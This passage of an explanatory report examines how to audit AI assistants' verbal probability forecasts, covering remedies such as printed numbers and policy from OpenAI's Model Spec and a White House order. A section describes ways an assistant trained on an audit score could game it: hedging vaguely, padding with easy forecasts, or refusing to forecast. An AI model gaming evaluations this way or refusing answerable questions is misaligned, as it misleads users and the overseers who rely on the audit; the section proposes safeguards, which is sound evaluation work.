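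Users may act on a forecast and change the outcome, so the auditor should report events that users can influence separately from those they cannot, such as central bank decisions. The auditor could measure the effect of the advice by withholding some forecasts at random, but withholding a useful warning is hard to justify when the stakes are high. The assistant can reduce the problem by stating the condition in the forecast, as in "if you change nothing, you will very likely miss a payment". The auditor would score this as a conditional forecast, which requires finding out whether the user changed anything.

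### How an advisor could game the audit

A developer may start training its assistant on the audit's score. Even if nobody intends to cheat, this training would reward any habit that improves the score, whether or not it helps users.

If the auditor drops every forecast that says "could", vagueness may be the easiest habit for the advisor to learn, because those forecasts are never scored. Counting them as 50%, as Mandel and Barnes did in their second analysis, removes this incentive.

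Suppose the 1,100 scored forecasts in the household finance audit averaged 0.15. Adding the 600 forecasts without a codable phrase, at 0.25 each, would raise the average to 0.185. Publishing both averages, along with the share of forecasts the auditor could score, lets readers see how vague the forecasts were. Forethought similarly proposes penalising AI systems for hedging in ways that obscure what they are committing to.

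An assistant could also raise its score by adding easy forecasts, such as that a large bank will probably still exist next year. Comparing the assistant with a baseline on the same events removes most of the benefit. Easy forecasts score about as well as the baseline, so they shrink the assistant's average advantage. They also shrink any disadvantage, so an assistant that forecasts worse than the baseline can still gain by adding them. Giving every assistant the same questions on the same day is a better safeguard. The auditor would need new questions each time to stop developers from training on the old ones, and Forethought recommends varying the evaluation methods too, for much the same reason.

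Finally, an assistant could make fewer forecasts by replying that nobody can predict the future. The auditor can record how many users asked for a forecast and what share of them received one. Forethought's plan for tracking public figures includes a similar check on who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. Some refusals are reasonable, so a low share doesn't prove gaming, but it is a reason to read a sample of the refusals. The auditor should also keep this share separate from accuracy, because a combined grade would let a developer make up for frequent refusals with easy forecasts.

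### Remedies and what they cost users

The audit found that users read 66% into forecasts that come true 82% of the time. The developer could respond in several ways.

| Remedy | What the user sees | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Number beside the word | "Likely (about 80%)" | More to read, and a number that may seem more exact than it is |
| Published lexicon | "Likely", with a definition on another page | The effort of finding and remembering the definition |
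| Hidden recorded number | "Likely" | The user gets no help from a number that the developer has |
| Recalibrated phrasing | "Very likely" | People used to the old wording may misread the new one |

Printing the number would probably help these users most. If they took "about 80%" to mean 80%, the gap would shrink from 16 points to 2, and its contribution to the Brier score would fall from 0.026 to 0.0004. If the assistant wrote "very likely" and users read that as 90%, the gap would be 8 points and would add 0.006. In practice, a number would help less than this, since almost a third of readers in Mandel and Irwin's experiment gave a best estimate outside the range they were shown.

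Montgomery, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) argue against relying on numbers because professionals face forms of uncertainty that percentages cannot capture. They want professional communities to work out together how AI systems should express this uncertainty. Their objection is strongest when the uncertainty is about what a test result means for a patient's life or which goal should come first, and weaker for yes-or-no questions such as whether a bank will cut rates by 31 May.

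A published lexicon would probably do more to make the model's wording consistent than to help users understand it, since few readers in earlier experiments understood the climate panel's phrases correctly even when given the definitions. A good model can apply a lexicon consistently, as GPT-5.4 did in the experiment by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues. But its score for putting phrases in the right order fell from 0.96 to 0.79 when the researchers replaced a seven-phrase list with a five-phrase one, so a developer should test the exact lexicon it plans to use.

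Recording a number with each forecast, as the Canadian analysts did, can help an auditor separate the model's judgment from its wording. If the numbers for the 300 "likely" forecasts averaged 80%, the model's estimates were good but "likely" was too weak a word. If they averaged 70%, the estimates themselves were too low. This works only if the model's prose is based on the recorded number, which the auditor would have to test.

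*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) presents a forecasting agent that records its base probability and how much it adjusts the odds for each relevant factor, along with its final answer. For example, a base probability of 40% means odds of 2 to 3. One factor that doubles the odds raises the probability to 57%, and another that multiplies them by 1.5 raises it to 67%. An auditor could use this record to check whether errors come from the base probability or the adjustments. Users would benefit only if the developer acted on the findings or showed them the probability.

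Recalibrating the phrasing is the least intrusive remedy because the answer stays the same length and contains no percentages. However, a correction fitted to one version or subject may not suit another. The calibration training that Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3, for example, carried over only partly to new types of arithmetic. Regular users may also have learned that the assistant's "likely" means about 80%, and they would then overestimate the chances when it started saying "very likely" instead. The developer should announce the change and repeat the audit afterwards.

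When advice could affect someone's money or health, a rounded number or range beside a word like "likely" seems worth the extra reading, provided an audit shows that the numbers are reasonably accurate. Words alone are easier to defend for casual questions. Microsoft similarly advises designers to use verbal hedges when the stakes are low, when users don't want precise figures or when no precise figures exist. It also tells them to match the certainty of the words to the system's performance, which they can do properly only if someone has measured that performance.

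### What developers and governments require

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec told models to express uncertainty whenever it would or should influence the user's behaviour, and to be more explicit when the stakes were high. By default, models were to use conversational phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asked for them. An assistant that followed this default would mostly produce forecasts without percentages, which are the hardest kind to audit.

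In that edition, OpenAI also ranked the possible results of an answer from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The Brier score gives the same order if no answer counts as 50%. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while one of 70% scores 0.09 or 0.49. But the ranking does not specify how much worse each result is than the one before, so it does not determine how confident a model should sound when the chance is 70%.

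OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the Model Spec edition of 29 October 2026 is built around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also changed some defaults and retired much of the detailed style guidance, so an auditor should not assume that the default against percentages still applies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new edition.

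OpenAI tests whether its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short written conversations, each with a note on what counts as compliance. Another model grades the replies. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The grader judges each reply without waiting to see whether any forecast comes true, so a model could hedge in the approved style, get full marks and still be badly calibrated.

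As director of the White House budget office, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, ordered federal agencies to include a rule about uncertainty in new contracts for language models. When users ask for factual information or analysis, the models must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The evidence for most forecasts is incomplete or contradictory, and a model could comply by writing "could" in every forecast.

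Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model or its data, user guidance and a way for users to report problems. They may also ask for test results, including scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous questions. Vought does not require a calibration record, though an agency could reasonably request one along with those results. User reports could not replace a calibration record because they would be mostly complaints. The order does not bind national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.
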